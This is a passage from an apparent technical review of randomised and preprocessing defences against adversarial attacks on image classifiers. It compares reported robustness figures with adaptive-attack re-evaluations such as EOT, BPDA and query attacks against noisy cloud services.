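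The second term rewards larger noise, and γ sets its weight. Because of the square root, the upward push on θ is five times as strong at 0.01 as at 0.25, so it acts mainly on noise that is close to zero. The divisor τ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term added for each pass through the training data. It reaches about 2.9 after ten passes and 5.2 after a hundred, so the push weakens and the network can settle. Training also stops θ from falling below a fixed minimum.

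Jeddi and colleagues followed PNI's test set-up, so their results are comparable with PNI's. The results are for a small 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no noise | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| PNI | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| PNI, noise switched off for the test | 85.48% | 42.55% | 31.45% |
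| Learn2Perturb | 83.62% | 58.41% | 51.13% |

PNI's gain in accuracy over adversarial training under PGD varied from 1.4 to 7.7 points across seven network sizes. Jeddi and colleagues report accuracies of 43.9% for adversarial training, 49.42% for PNI and 56.06% for Learn2Perturb on a larger 18-layer network.

In the PNI paper, He and colleagues argue that PNI mainly makes the network itself more robust, by discouraging overfitting, and that confused attack gradients play only a minor part. When they ran PGD for up to 100 steps, accuracy stopped falling after about 40. Adversarial examples also transferred from a PNI network to an adversarially trained one about as well as the reverse, with accuracy near 75% both ways. But with its noise switched off, the PNI network was almost eight points less robust than the network trained without noise. Its clean accuracy did not suffer, so the lost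 robustness cannot be explained by the network being unable to work without noise. Most of the measured benefit depends on noise being present during the attack, and seven PGD steps with one draw of noise each are not enough to tell whether that noise disrupts the perturbation or merely makes the gradients erratic. When Jeddi and colleagues used EOT with 80 draws per gradient, Learn2Perturb kept 53.34% accuracy and PNI 48.65%.

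Jeddi and colleagues also varied the confidence margin in the C&W attack, which is the amount by which the wrong label's score must lead. With a margin of zero, PNI classified 66.9% of the attacked images correctly and Learn2Perturb 83.6%. With a margin of 5, the figures fell to 0.8% and 34.8%. An adversarially trained network without noise scored zero at every margin, since this attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. The high scores at zero margin therefore came from noise moving examples that lay barely past the decision boundary back across it, and most of the protection disappeared at the larger margin.

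The location of PNI's noise would also matter in split inference. Only the first layers kept most of their noise, and a phone would run those layers, so an attacker who controls the phone could switch off most of the noise.

### Reinforcing the classifier's own answer

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, replace random noise with a perturbation calculated for each input. Their anti-adversary layer first classifies the input x and assumes that the resulting label ŷ is correct. It then moves the image in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in ŷ:

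γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − α · sign(∇L(f(x + γₖ), ŷ))

The perturbation γ starts at zero, and after K steps the classifier labels x + γ. This is almost PGD in reverse, but it uses the classifier's own prediction and doesn't limit the total change. In most tests, Alfarra and colleagues used two steps of 0.15, so a pixel value could change by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255. The network needs no retraining, but each prediction takes three forward passes and two gradient calculations instead of one forward pass. Since the gradients run through the whole network, a split system would normally have to compute the perturbation in the cloud.

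Alfarra and colleagues tested the layer with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. The layer raised the robust accuracy of their best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 60.53% to 79.21% and left its clean accuracy at 88.25%. The average gain in robust accuracy over five such networks was about 19 points. The layer also helped a network without adversarial training against query attacks, raising its accuracy from 4.8% to 72.7% under one that used 10,000 queries.

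Alfarra and colleagues describe an obvious weakness in their layer. An attacker can ignore the layer and find a perturbation that fools the original classifier. The layer then takes the wrong label as ŷ and makes the classifier more confident in it. They conclude that the original classifier's robust accuracy is a lower bound on the defended classifier's, but their argument implies that it is an upper bound. If every example that fools the original classifier also fools the defended one, the defence cannot make the system more robust in the worst case.

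Under AutoAttack, the original network misclassified 39.47% of the test images. Sending the same altered images to the defended network should limit its accuracy to about 60.53%, unless the layer's large steps happen to correct some of the wrong labels. The reported accuracy is much higher, at 79.21%, because AutoAttack was run with the layer in place and missed adversarial examples that it could find without it.

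### Perturbing the picture before an attacker sees it

The anti-adversary layer has to guess the label of an image that someone may already have altered, whereas a defender who acts before the attacker can work from the clean image. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Arden's) proposes that users perturb their pictures before publishing them, so that other people's classifiers still label the pictures correctly if someone later tampers with them.

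The classifier then computes f(x + d + δ), where d is the user's perturbation and δ the attacker's. The attacker sees x + d before choosing δ, so d has to move the image further from the boundary. Random noise in d would not disrupt the attack. In the linear example, a user with a limit of 8/255 can raise the score from 10 to about 106. The strongest attack within the same limit brings it back to 10, so the label is still correct.

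To calculate d, an accurate classifier first supplies the label. A separate, adversarially trained network supplies the gradients, for two steps:

1. A forward step moves the image in the direction that lowers the loss for that label.
2. A backward step finds an adversarial perturbation and moves the image the same distance in the opposite direction.

Each gradient is an average over 20 noisy copies of the image. The user doesn't need to know which network will classify the image, because adversarially trained networks tend to have similar gradients. The gradients of the network used for the defence and those of one target had an average similarity of 0.49, where 1 means the same direction. For two networks without adversarial training, the similarity was about 0.01 or less. The method only protects targets that are also adversarially trained.

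On CIFAR-10, the perturbation raised one target's accuracy under AutoAttack from 74.0% to 86.3%. On ImageNet, with an attack limit of 4/255, it raised another target's accuracy from 67.0% to 78.2%. Clean accuracy also rose by about two points on both, probably because d pushes the image towards the label chosen by another accurate classifier, which makes the target more likely to choose that label too. AutoAttack is a more convincing test here than it is for a noisy network, because the defence is already in the image and the target has no noise, so the attack can compute correct gradients.

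The attacker can move only a limited distance from the published image, which makes sense for someone who has only that version. An attacker who obtains the original can attack it directly, as if there were no defence. The method also protects only against tampering by someone other than the user, not against a user who wants the wrong label.

Wang and colleagues devised a reversal test for an attacker who knows how the user calculated d. The attacker runs the defence again on the published image. With the same network supplying the gradients, the second perturbation closely resembles the first, so subtracting it roughly restores the original:

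restored image = x_d − (Def(x_d) − x_d)

Here x_d is the published image and Def is the defence. On CIFAR-10, this test reduced robust accuracy from 86.3% to 76.2%. Robust accuracy for undefended images was 74.0%, so the test removed about four-fifths of the defence's gain. The same test reduced the robust accuracy of Bi-Level, an earlier preemptive method, from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the undefended level.

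The reversal worked much less well when the attacker had to use a substitute for the user's network. Wang and colleagues consider full knowledge unrealistic because users can keep their choice of network secret. But the networks in these experiments are public, and only adversarially trained ones are good choices. An attacker could try the likely candidates one at a time, so the choice is a weak secret under Kerckhoffs' principle.

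### Image filters on mobile networks

Filtering an image before classification requires almost no computation on a phone. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested six such defences in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*. None of the six is random, but Dziedzic and Krishnan's comparison suggests that this lack of randomness makes little difference to how they work. ResNet50 is a standard large network, while MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 reduce computation by filtering each channel of an image separately before combining the results.

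The test used 500 images that all three networks classified correctly. Its only attack was FGSM, which it did not adapt to the filters. The table shows the share of successful adversarial examples that regained the correct label at the smallest perturbation.

| Defence | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4-bit colour | 52.23% | 16.30% | 0.20% |
| Blur, then JPEG compression | 31.21% | 25.99% | 0.00% |
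| Blur | 29.09% | 17.62% | 0.40% |
| Median filter | 22.08% | 13.22% | 0.00% |
| JPEG compression | 22.08% | 18.28% | 0.60% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 15.71% | 5.51% | 0.40% |

MobileNetV2 recovered less than 9% at every larger perturbation. Mukta and colleagues conclude that the mobile designs themselves make filtering ineffective. The evidence for MobileNetV2 is reasonable at the smallest setting, where the reported image quality implies that the perturbations on it and ResNet50 were equal. At the two largest settings, image quality implies that the perturbation on ResNet50 was about twice as large, so those results are not directly comparable.

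The EfficientNetB0 results are more doubtful. The reported difference between its original and attacked images is the same at every attack strength, about 150 of the 255 pixel levels. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal scaling and exclude the model from their image-quality comparison, but they keep its recovery rates. If the classifier received images that far from the originals, it would fail even without an attack.

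Mukta and colleagues suggest using the filters to detect attacks instead, by classifying each image with and without a filter and rejecting it if the two outputs differ greatly. Their results on EfficientNetB0 suggest that this rule could reject mostly clean images, because the filters changed many correct predictions on clean images while attacked images stayed misclassified. They did not test the rule, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knew of it could keep the difference small.

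Similar filters did much better in *MissClick* (2026), which attacks models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. JPEG compression or blur cut the success rate of its untargeted attack from 75.07% to below 21% on one model and from 72.93% to below 17% on another. This attack also did not account for the filters, and *MissClick* cautions that the results do not establish robustness to an attack optimised through them. Results can differ this much between fixed-attack tests because they depend on the attack as well as the defence.

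A fixed attack can prove that a defence is weak, because each adversarial example it finds within the allowed perturbation size is a real failure. A high score against the attack shows only that the defence stops those particular examples. Stopping them can still be useful, for example when doctored images made to fool a different system are already in circulation. The score is even weaker evidence of robustness if the designer tuned the noise against the same attack.

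Mukta and colleagues argue that a defence that fails against FGSM, the weakest attack, must also fail against every stronger one. This holds for an attacker who can choose any perturbation within the limit, since that attacker could reuse the FGSM examples, but it does not hold for another fixed attack. C&W is much stronger than FGSM at finding adversarial examples, but at its usual setting it leaves them close to the decision boundary, where a filter or a little noise is most likely to undo them.

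## White-box attacks designed for a noisy defence

An attack that is not adapted to a noisy classifier can fail because the noise makes the classifier harder to fool, or only because it gives the attack misleading gradients. The measured accuracy looks the same in both cases. An adaptive attacker with white-box access first corrects the gradients for the noise, so any accuracy that remains is better evidence of robustness.

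### Averaging over the noise

When a classifier adds random noise n to its input, the loss on a given image x changes from run to run. The attacker can aim at the average loss instead:

J(x) = E[L(f(x + n), y)]

E stands for the average over every value the noise can take, weighted by its probability. If the noise could only be +a or −a, with equal probability, J(x) would be ½L(f(x + a), y) + ½L(f(x − a), y). The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, and these weights don't depend on x, so

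∇J(x) = E[∇L(f(x + n), y)]

The gradient of the expected loss therefore equals the expected gradient. The attacker can't average over every possible noise value, but can draw K samples from the same distribution and use their mean:

∇J(x) ≈ (1/K) · Σ ∇L(f(x + nₖ), y)

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the attack's gradient over many random draws of the noise. The attacker needs to know the distribution of the noise but not the particular draw that the defender will use. The method also works when the noise is added to the features of a split network, if the attacker can compute gradients through both the device's layers and the cloud's. If the noise depends on the image, as in adaptive noise injection, the attacker writes it as a function of the image and a standard Gaussian sample, and computes the gradient through that function too.

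Combined with PGD, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the perturbation limit around the original image.
2. Draw K new noise samples.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss under each sample and average the K gradients.
4. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction of the sign of its average gradient, then bring the image back within the limit.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

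The estimate improves slowly as K grows. If the gradient for one pixel has a standard deviation of s across noise draws, the average of K independent draws has a variance of s²/K and so a standard deviation of s/√K. With K = 20, the error is about 22% as large as that of a single draw. Halving it would take 80 draws.

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so its progress depends on how often that sign is right. If the true gradient is 1, s is 4 and the errors are roughly Gaussian, a single draw gives the right sign about 60% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 87%, and 80 draws to 99%. In 100 steps with one draw each, the pixel moves the right way about 60 times and the wrong way about 40 times, a net gain of 20 steps. With 20 draws per step the net gain is about 74, but the attack needs 2,000 gradient calculations instead of 100. A tester who allows the same computing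 time for a noisy classifier as for an ordinary one therefore makes the noisy one look more robust than it is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, rejects such limits on the attacker, on the grounds that a defence does not become more robust when each adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

The gradients differ between draws because the classifier is curved. For small noise, the gradient of a score f is approximately

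∇f(x + n) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hn

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. A linear classifier has no curvature, so every draw gives the same gradient and ordinary PGD is enough. In a deep network, the term Hn changes with each draw but averages to zero if the noise does. EOT removes this obstacle, but the noise may still offer some real protection. The average loss J is a smoothed version of the original loss, and its peaks may be lower or further away, which can put them out of the attacker's reach.

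### Steps that have no useful gradient

Averaging doesn't help when every draw gives a useless gradient. Rounding colours to 4 bits, for example, leaves 16 levels, which are 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. Pixel values of 120 and 121 both become 119. A tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero.

Athalye and colleagues introduced a way round this, backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence exactly as designed to get the classifier's output, then substitutes a smooth approximation for the awkward step when calculating the gradient. Many preprocessing steps g leave the image nearly unchanged, so the simplest approximation is the identity, which passes the gradient straight through:

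∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the rounding example, the attacker classifies the image with the value 119, computes the gradient there and applies it to the pixel whose value is 120. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps. The attacker should make the substitution only when calculating the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used an approximation to compute the output, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. For a step that is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT.

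Athalye and colleagues call a defence's gradients obfuscated when its design leaves gradient attacks with no useful direction to follow. Rounding makes gradients zero or undefined, and randomness makes them erratic. Long chains of computation can also obfuscate gradients, which may shrink to almost nothing or become enormous as they pass back through the chain.

Some test results are signs of obfuscated gradients because they should be impossible if an attack is working properly. A single-step attack may do better than one with many steps, or random search may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. Allowing larger perturbations may fail to increase the success rate, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size may succeed less than 100% of the time. An attack without access to gradients may also beat a white-box one. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each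 colour value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network. A white-box attacker could have used the same examples, so the robust accuracy was at most 67%.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. One was a method for detecting adversarial examples. Seven of the nine had obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

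The table gives four of the results. The first two defences use ImageNet and the other two use CIFAR-10, so the rows are not comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
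| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Random resizing and padding shows why the attacker should draw new noise at every step. The defence enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Their adversarial examples fitted the chosen combinations and often failed on others. EOT can estimate the average over all 12,528 by drawing a fresh sample at each step. The resulting examples produced the intended wrong label on all the test images, with Athalye and colleagues counting a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten runs.

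Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its original evaluation used only a single gradient step, computed from one random draw. An attack with many steps and ten draws per step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to zero at 0.031 (about 8/255).

The patch defence's designers said it was strong largely because attackers did not know its random choices. Athalye and colleagues broke it without knowing those choices; they knew only how the defence made them. Adversarial training, by contrast, does not obfuscate gradients, and they measured its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 47%, consistent with its designers' claims. Adding thermometer encoding made adversarial training less robust, because the network had trained against an attack too weak to find most of the adversarial examples.

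### Attacking the wrong objective

After 2018, most designers began to include adaptive attacks in their own evaluations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which their designers had tested this way. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, most of them to the level of a baseline model. They had chosen the defences for variety, not at random, but they reported every one they had selected at the start. They sent their findings to the designers, and all but one replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

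Tramèr and colleagues' attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many evaluations maximised a loss that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed. Even a perfect optimiser may then fail, because the classifier may still label the highest-loss input correctly.

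EOT can't correct this mistake, since it only estimates the gradient of whatever loss the attacker has chosen. The average cross-entropy loss, the usual choice, can itself mislead. Take a noisy classifier with two labels and compare two perturbed images:

- On image A, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 under every noise draw, so it is always wrong. The average loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92.
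- On image B, it gives the correct label 0.9 in nine draws out of ten and 0.00001 in the tenth, so it is right 90% of the time. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 11.5, or about 1.25.

An attacker who maximises the average loss will choose image B, even though only image A defeats the classifier. Taking more noise samples only makes the attacker more certain of the wrong choice. A better objective here would average the classifier's outputs over the noise before computing the loss. Image A would then have the higher loss, because its average probability for the correct label is 0.4, compared with 0.81 for B.

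### Random transformations and slow attacks

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) measured how much such choices matter. It studied Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies a random series of changes to the image, such as blurring, added noise, cropping and colour shifts. BaRT's designers had reported a robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences.

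BaRT's designers had already used BPDA in their tests. They trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and supply its gradients. But each output pixel of that network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network could not imitate a crop, which moves parts of a 224-pixel image much further. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, whose original code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255. The attack was weaker when it used the imitation networks for most transformations, which left accuracy at 52.32%, than when it used the identity, which left accuracy at 36.49%. Accuracy fell to 25.24% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed and the imitation networks elsewhere.

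They then built the strongest defence of this kind that they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients, searched automatically for the best settings, and averaged the classifier's output over several transformed copies of each image. The table shows its accuracy under different attacks, with perturbation limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
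|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
| PGD with EOT, usual loss | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| Improved attack with EOT | 29.91% | 6.34% |

The ordinary EOT attack was almost as effective as the improved one on CIFAR-10, but it almost always failed on Imagenette. A tester who used only the ordinary attack on Imagenette would have reported about 70% robust accuracy for a defence whose actual robust accuracy was 6% or less.

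The improved attack differs in three ways. It maximises a new loss, the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one, after averaging the network's raw scores over the random transformations. It halves the contribution of the network's main layers to the gradient, relative to the shortcuts around them, to give less weight to the parts that vary most between transformations. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, so the attack averages across steps as well as over the random draws within each step. The new loss and reweighting without momentum left 51% accuracy, while momentum alone left 23%.

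Sitawarin and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to steadier gradients. The usual EOT estimate is correct on average, but it can vary so much that the attack makes little progress in the steps allowed. Even the improved attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy stopped falling, compared with about ten for many networks without randomness.

AutoAttack did worst because it was designed for classifiers that always give the same image the same label. It usually stops attacking an image at the first wrong label. When a classifier adds random noise, that label may be due to an unlucky draw, and the next draw may give the right one. High accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a noisy defence is robust, even when the tester adds expectation over transformation (EOT).

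### Defences that process each image before classifying it

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run extra optimisation or repeated processing on every input. Only three involve randomness, but all nine make gradients harder to use. The table covers five of the nine on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The "network alone" column gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the added defence.

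| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Network alone | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Counter-perturbation from a random start | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Restoring natural image structure | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Making altered copies of the image agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| Adding noise, then removing it | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

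Four of the nine defences slightly weakened an already robust classifier, and most of the others improved it only a little.

The anti-adversary layer, which pushes each image towards the label the classifier has already chosen, made no difference to robustness. Croce and colleagues used a variant of PGD to compute adversarial examples on the network alone, and these reduced accuracy to 63.7% with or without the layer. An attack that used only the predicted labels left accuracy at 66.6% in both cases. The layer had seemed to work because it makes the classifier extremely confident almost everywhere. The cross-entropy loss is then close to zero over large regions, so its gradient is too small to guide the attack well, but the boundaries between labels do not move.

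A default behaviour of the AutoAttack software had inflated several of the original results. Designers often ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and transferred the output to the defended one. The software returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example, so against a fairly robust network most of the "attacked" images were unchanged. For one defence, transferring this output gave 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred the highest-loss perturbations they could find, including those that had not fooled the underlying network, accuracy was 52.2%.

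The last row of the table is an early example of purification with a generative model, of which diffusion purification is the best-known form. A diffusion model learns to produce images by starting from noise and removing it a little at a time. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image to mask any adversarial perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

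The early version that Croce and colleagues tested adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 pixel levels, which is eight times the attacker's limit. It takes ten denoising steps, repeats the process for ten noisy copies and averages the classifier's outputs. Its designers had attacked it with EOT and BPDA, treating the whole denoising process as the identity when calculating gradients. This approximation was unnecessary because every step had an exact gradient. With exact gradients and 200 noise draws per step, a ten-step attack reduced accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. The network alone had no robustness, so purification provided some protection. However, it provided less than ordinary adversarial training and required much more computation.

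DiffPure, a later diffusion defence, is harder to test because an exact gradient requires the intermediate results of a long series of denoising steps. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) compared it with their own defence on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Under a PGD attack that ignored the defence, DiffPure kept 65.43% accuracy with one standard network and 61.55% with another. With EOT, these figures fell to 36.43% and 37.55%. They did not have enough memory to compute the full gradients, so the true robust accuracy may well be lower. Guesmi and Shafique had an interest in DiffPure performing poorly, but an incomplete attack makes it look more robust. In their timings, DiffPure also took 5.5 to 17 seconds per image, which would be a serious drawback for a cloud service.

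### Does training on the noise help?

An attacker doesn't always need to know which noise the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan made adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 classifier with Laplace noise at its input, allowing the attack only one adaptive step, and then tried them on the same network with other kinds of noise. Accuracy was 23.80% with Gaussian noise, 39.15% with uniform noise and 46.70% with Laplace noise. The Gaussian result is the lowest in their table, although their text gives about 23.8% as the highest accuracy that any random defence kept. Even 46.70% is far below the roughly 85% that such defences reached against fixed attacks, and with unlimited adaptive steps the attack could reduce accuracy to zero.

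These networks were not trained with the noise, and Dziedzic and Krishnan consider such training essential against adaptive attacks. Their main example is RobustNet, which adds noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference. Using ten EOT draws per step lowered its accuracy by only about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had little additional effect. Combining RobustNet with adversarial training gave better results than adversarial training alone. But Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that RobustNet's randomness obfuscates its gradients and that EOT only partly overcomes this, so its accuracy under attack may overstate its robustness.

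The random-transformation experiments are a tougher test of the same argument, because Sitawarin and colleagues also trained their networks on the transformations. That was not enough on Imagenette, where accuracy still fell to 6.34%. On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 29.91%, compared with zero for a normally trained network. They then added adversarial training:

| Network | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
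| Random transformations | 6.34% | 29.91% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 8.68% | 41.30% |
| Adversarial training without randomness | 37.10% | 45.30% |

Training on the noise can therefore help, but in these tests adversarial training without any randomness did better. Randomness may even have made the training less effective. Adversarial training depends on finding strong adversarial examples, and Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per training example, when a good attack on their defence took more than a thousand.

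Training on the noise can also make EOT easier. A network that has learned to give the same answer under every draw of the noise may also respond similarly to small input changes under every draw. Its gradients then point in similar directions, so the attacker needs fewer samples to estimate their average. Guesmi and Shafique call this similarity gradient consensus, measure it by the squared cosine of the angle between two gradients, and attribute the failure of most random defences to it.

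Their own defence, DRIFT, places four small trainable filters in front of a frozen classifier. In one experiment, they trained the filters only to preserve correct answers, on clean images and on adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier. The table shows accuracy under PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255, first when the attacker ignored the filters and then when the attacker used EOT.

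| Classifier | Attack ignores the filters | Attack accounts for the filters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 75.66% | 3.70% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.25% | 2.65% |
| DeiT-S | 79.55% | 9.52% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.12% | 8.47% |

The filters had learned to resist one particular source of adversarial examples. They gave almost no protection once the attacker computed gradients through them.

### When the adaptive attack fails

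An adaptive attack, like any other, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A low bound shows that the tested version of the defence is not robust, but it doesn't show that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness. A high bound is harder to interpret, because the classifier may be robust, or the attacker may have used noisy gradients, chosen the wrong loss or stopped too soon.

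In the full version of DRIFT, Guesmi and Shafique added two terms to the training loss that push the filters' gradients towards right angles with one another. Under PGD with EOT, accuracy rose from 3.70% to 53.78% on ResNet-v2 and lay between 48% and 57% on all four classifiers. According to their theory, an adversarial example made for one filter should then rarely work on another, but an adaptive attacker targets all the filters together. Suppose the four gradients have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Their sum has length 2, and a small step of length s along it raises the loss for each filter by s/2. If the gradients all pointed the same way, a step of the same length along their sum would raise each loss by s. Putting the four gradients at right angles therefore halves the effect of a small step but doesn't stop the attack.

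A stronger attack might lower DRIFT's accuracy further than these tests did. They used 40 steps, and DRIFT is designed to make gradients disagree, which made random transformations slow to attack. Adding BPDA to EOT raised DRIFT's accuracy on ResNet-v2 from 53.78% to 60.19%, presumably because the filters already have exact gradients, so BPDA's approximation can only weaken the attack. A fixed attack that ignored the filters left the same classifier with 53.44% accuracy, slightly less than the adaptive PGD attack did. Guesmi and Shafique checked that DRIFT's gradients are neither vanishing nor inaccurate, but they used the same random draws on both sides of each comparison, so the check can't show how much the gradients vary between draws.

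A failed attack is easier to interpret when the defence has no randomness. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that shifts an image by a few pixels in every direction, undoes each shift in the features and averages the results. The defence can use every shift up to a chosen distance, so an attacker can compute the exact gradient without sampling. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the defence raised accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.37% to 55.17% when the attacker ignored the defence, and to 52.39% when the attacker used the gradients of every shifted copy.

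About two-thirds of the gain survived this adaptive attack, and erratic gradients can't explain the part that survived. But the only AutoAttack result Lao and colleagues report for the defence on this network, 49.78%, comes from an attacker who ignored the shifts. The six-point gain that remains under PGD is about as large as the error Croce and colleagues found in two of the defences they re-tested, where accuracy fell from a reported 57.76% to 52.2% and from 63.83% to 58.4%.

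## Query attacks on a cloud classifier that adds noise

A query attacker has to work out from the model's answers alone which changes to an image would help fool it. If the cloud adds fresh noise to every query, each answer is slightly off, and so is what the attacker infers from it. Noise far too weak to undo a finished perturbation may still make these inferences unreliable. The cloud has to add the noise, because an attacker who controls the phone can leave out client-side noise.

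### How noise corrupts the attacker's measurements

A score-based attack uses the scores that the service returns for each label. Write f(x) for the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. To find a way down, the attacker picks a random direction u, takes a small step of size μ along it and compares two answers:

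g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

If a step with μ = 0.01 lowers the margin from 2.00 to 1.98, the fraction is −2, so the margin falls at a rate of 2 along u. This is the slope in only one direction, so the attacker averages g over many random directions to estimate the whole gradient. The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack works this way.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a service that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to the input of every query. The two answers then contain independent noise, and the estimate becomes

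g = [f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)] / μ · u

where v₁ and v₂ are separate draws from a standard Gaussian. Close to x, the margin is roughly linear. The attacker's step then changes the difference between the answers by an amount with standard deviation μ‖∇f‖, and the defender's noise changes it by an amount with standard deviation √2 · ν‖∇f‖. The steepness of the margin cancels, which leaves noise √2 · ν/μ times as large as the signal. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001, values from one of Qin and colleagues' tests, the noise is about 28 times as large. If the service used the same noise for both answers, it would cancel out of the difference, so the defence depends on fresh draws.

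Other attacks don't estimate a gradient. The Square attack, one of the strongest, recolours a randomly placed square patch and keeps the change if the margin falls. Noise makes such a search keep some changes that raise the margin and reject some that lower it. In the linear approximation with Gaussian steps, a comparison gives the wrong sign with probability arctan(√2 · ν/μ)/π. That is 30% when ν equals μ, 39% when ν is twice μ, and 49%, close to chance, when ν is 20 times μ.

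### What the query bound proves

Qin and colleagues derived a bound on the queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs to bring the average squared gradient of the smoothed margin below a threshold δ. Up to a constant, it is

(ν/μ + √2/2)² · d³L₀⁵R / (εδ²)

Here d is the number of input values, L₀ is the steepest rate at which the margin can change, R is the limit on the perturbation, and ε is the permitted gap between two smoothed versions of the margin. Only the first factor depends on the noise. The table shows how the bound grows relative to its value without noise. If the margin were exactly linear, an attacker would need 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as many random directions as without noise to estimate the gradient equally accurately. The last column shows this factor for comparison.

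| ν/μ | Growth of the bound | Growth for a linear margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 9 |
| 20 | 858 | 801 |

The bound is an upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs, so the attack may need far fewer. The bound is also very loose. For a CIFAR-10 image, d³ alone is 29 billion, while NES needed an average of 466 queries for each success against an undefended network. With ν at 20 times μ, NES still fooled the classifier on 51.6% of CIFAR-10 images within 10,000 queries, and the successful attacks took an average of 1,448 queries.

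Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender needs a lower bound on the attacker's work. Qin and colleagues' result for search attacks has the same flaw. They show that noise reverses the sign of a comparison with probability at most 2L₀ν√d/|h|, where h is the true change in the margin. This is only an upper bound on how often the noise misleads the attacker, so it would hold even if the noise never did.

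### Small noise against ordinary query attacks

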